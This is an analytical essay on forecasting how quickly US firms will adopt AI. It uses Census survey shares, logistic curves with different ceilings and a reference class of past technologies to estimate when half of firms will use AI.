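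Most of the forecasts Todd checked were about AI's capabilities or revenue. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

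In the forecast about diffusion, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. This measures depth of use, so forecasters underestimated more than the number of people trying chatbots. However, the miss of 1.7 percentage points was much smaller than the one in mathematics. Forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

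Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Adoption curves are similar near the bottom, where each doubling takes about the same time.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supports a milder version of Todd's conclusion. It compares median forecasts with results on several tests of AI systems and finds smaller errors. The median forecast was almost exactly right on one set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. It was too low on simple computer tasks, at 60% against 72.6%, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

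The history of robot adoption is a reason not to extend Todd's finding too far into the future. Someone scoring Haustein and Maier's forecast in 1985 would also have found that robots had spread faster than the two thought reasonable, but Japan's slump began only a few years later. The eighteen months in which AI beat expectations are good evidence that forecasters should have trusted the recent trend, but they don't help much in predicting what will happen by 2035.

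Firms have been better at predicting their own use of AI. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that use at the end of June was in line with this. The next winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms expected use to reach 22% within six months. Use averaged about 21% across the survey rounds from mid-May to late July 2026. Managers know what they are about to buy, so their forecasts are useful for six months ahead but probably not for much longer.

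### A curve for AI in US firms

In the Census Bureau's survey, 17.3% of US firms used AI in the two weeks to 16 November 2025, and 24.6% did in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. That increase over 322 days (0.88 years) is equivalent to growth of 49% a year, almost the same as the growth in robot density that Tani found. If this trend were extended as Tani's was above, the share of firms using AI would reach 100% by the spring of 2030 and about 150% a year later, which is impossible.

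A logistic curve avoids that absurdity. To fit one, divide each share by the ceiling K to get a fraction p, and take ln(p / (1 − p)), which rises in a straight line over time on a logistic curve. With a ceiling of 100%:

ln(0.173 / 0.827) = −1.565

ln(0.246 / 0.754) = −1.120

b = (−1.120 + 1.565) / 0.88 ≈ 0.50

The curve reaches half of firms when the logarithm is zero. At 0.50 a year, the logarithm would take 1.120 / 0.50, or about 2.2 years, to rise from −1.120 to zero. Half of US firms would therefore use AI around the end of 2028. Going from 10% to 90% would take 8.7 years.

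The result depends on the ceiling, and two figures aren't enough to determine it, because a curve with any ceiling above 24.6% can pass exactly through both.

| Ceiling | Speed b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Half of all firms | Share at end of 2027 | Share at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 8.7 | End of 2028 | 38% | 73% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 7.2 | End of 2029 | 36% | 54% |
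| 40% | 0.84 | 5.2 | Never | 33% | 39% |

Of the three curves, the one with the lowest ceiling rises fastest relative to its ceiling, going from 10% to 90% of it in five years. Reporting only that speed would make AI seem to spread fastest in the case where it ultimately spreads least. The three curves are five points apart at the end of 2027 and 34 points apart three years later.

AI adoption could level off at a low share of firms. More than half of American manufacturers told the Census Bureau that robots did not apply to their business. AI can do a much wider range of tasks, so its limit should be higher, but many very small firms have little office work. AI could also spread to nearly every firm because software suppliers build it into products that firms already use. The measured share would then depend on whether managers notice and report it.

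Kent Applied lists 24 survey rounds between the two dates. Fitting a straight line to all 24, after the same conversion, again gives b = 0.50 and puts the midpoint in early 2029. But growth sped up, from b = 0.39 in the first 12 rounds to b = 0.65 in the last 12. At the slower rate, adoption would reach half of firms in the summer of 2029, and at the faster rate, in mid-2028.

Two-point forecasts can also change a lot depending on which survey round they start from. The share was 18.9% in the round ending 25 January 2026 and 17.5% in the next one, two weeks later. With the same October figure as the end point, the 10-to-90 time is 9.0 years starting from the January round and 6.7 years starting from the February round. Each round goes to a different group of businesses, so some of the movement between rounds is chance.

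The Census Bureau reworded its survey question in October. The two rounds since then are too few to show whether the faster growth has continued, and they may not be comparable with earlier rounds.

The same method gives no useful answer for robots. The share of US manufacturers with robots was 8.7% in 2016–18 and 8.3% in the 2023 round of the same survey, so a logistic curve through those two figures slopes slightly downward and never reaches half. Yet in some industries, half of the major firms had robots decades ago. A few figures from late in a technology's spread are as poor a guide to its whole history as a few early ones.

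### A procedure for forecasting

A better forecast combines AI's own curve with the record of other technologies. The first step is to choose what to measure and for which group, because different measures reach 50% at very different times. In the payments data reported by the FRED Blog, more than half of businesses already pay for AI, though the companies in those data are not typical. If workers' use of generative AI keeps growing as it has since late 2024, half of American workers will use it by around the end of 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, Willison's averages rose from around 30% to 40.7% between late January and early October 2026, which points to half of large firms using AI by the spring of 2027. The example below is about the share of all US employer firms that use AI in any business function.

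The next step is to choose several past technologies before looking closely at AI, and to measure them all the same way. The table uses figures from earlier sections, with a ceiling of 100% throughout. The two figures for major firms assume that the first user in an industry is one firm in a hundred.

| Technology and users | Speed b | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Numerically controlled machine tools, major US firms | 0.92 | 4.8 |
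| Industrial robots, major US firms | 0.38 | 11.5 |
| Internet at work, US workers, 1997–2003 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Computers at work, US workers, 1984–93 | 0.11 | 41 |

The average is 19.4 years, more than twice the 8.7 years from AI's own figures. Kahneman and Tversky's formula combines the two, weighting the AI figures by r, which is how far the forecaster trusts them. With r at 0.5, which is a guess, the result is 19.4 + 0.5 × (8.7 − 19.4), or about 14 years. Starting from the known share of 24.6%, a curve at that speed reaches half of firms in about May 2030. If the forecaster ignores AI's own growth (r = 0), the date is autumn 2031.

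This class is small and includes no failures. Two rows cover major firms, which usually adopt early, and the other two cover workers. The average covers a range from five to 41 years, so the choice of technologies matters at least as much as the formula.

The third step is to adjust for differences between AI and the technologies in the class, and to state each difference. AI runs on equipment that most firms already own, whereas workers in 1984 couldn't use a computer until their employer had bought one, so a forecaster might reasonably drop the computer row. The class average then falls to 12 years and the combined figure to 10.4, which gives a forecast that half of firms will use AI by about the middle of 2029. Stating the reason for an adjustment lets others disagree with it. For example, a reader who thinks that small firms will be slow might keep the computer row to offset the two rows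 for major firms.

AI's low cost and ease of use have already sped up its growth since 2025, so the 8.7 years includes their effect. A forecaster should not also drop slow technologies from the class for the same reasons, or raise r because AI looks different, since each change would count these advantages again.

The fourth step is to give a range. The calculations put the date when half of US firms use AI between mid-2028, if the faster growth of the past six months continues, and autumn 2031, if AI slows to the average pace of the older technologies. A central estimate of 2029 or 2030 is reasonable. The forecaster should state separately the chance that the share never reaches half, because "never" can't be averaged with a date. The range leaves out shocks such as a deep recession, a severe shortage of computing power or a strict new law, and Japan's robot slump shows how much one event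 can matter.

These dates don't measure how much firms will use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that most firms that used AI last winter used it in only a few business functions, and a firm with one chatbot subscription counts towards the half. There are far fewer data for forecasting depth of use. Todd predicts that AI will assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7% at the end of 2025. If that means the end of 2027, a logistic curve through both figures with a ceiling of 100% reaches half of all tasks late in 2032. This date is much less reliable than the one for firms, because the 12% is itself a forecast and the ceiling is a guess.

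Future survey results could change this forecast. In October 2027, the survey should show about 35% of firms using AI if the ceiling is 100% and the speed remains 0.50. A share near 29% would mean that AI adoption had slowed to the average speed of the four older technologies, and a share above 38% would support the faster growth of mid-2026. That round couldn't rule out a ceiling of 60% or 40%, because those curves give 34% and 32%, and single rounds have moved by more than a point. By October 2028, ceilings of 100%, 60% and 40% give shares of 47%, 42% and 36%, which are far enough apart for the survey to distinguish, provided the Census Bureau hasn't changed the question again.
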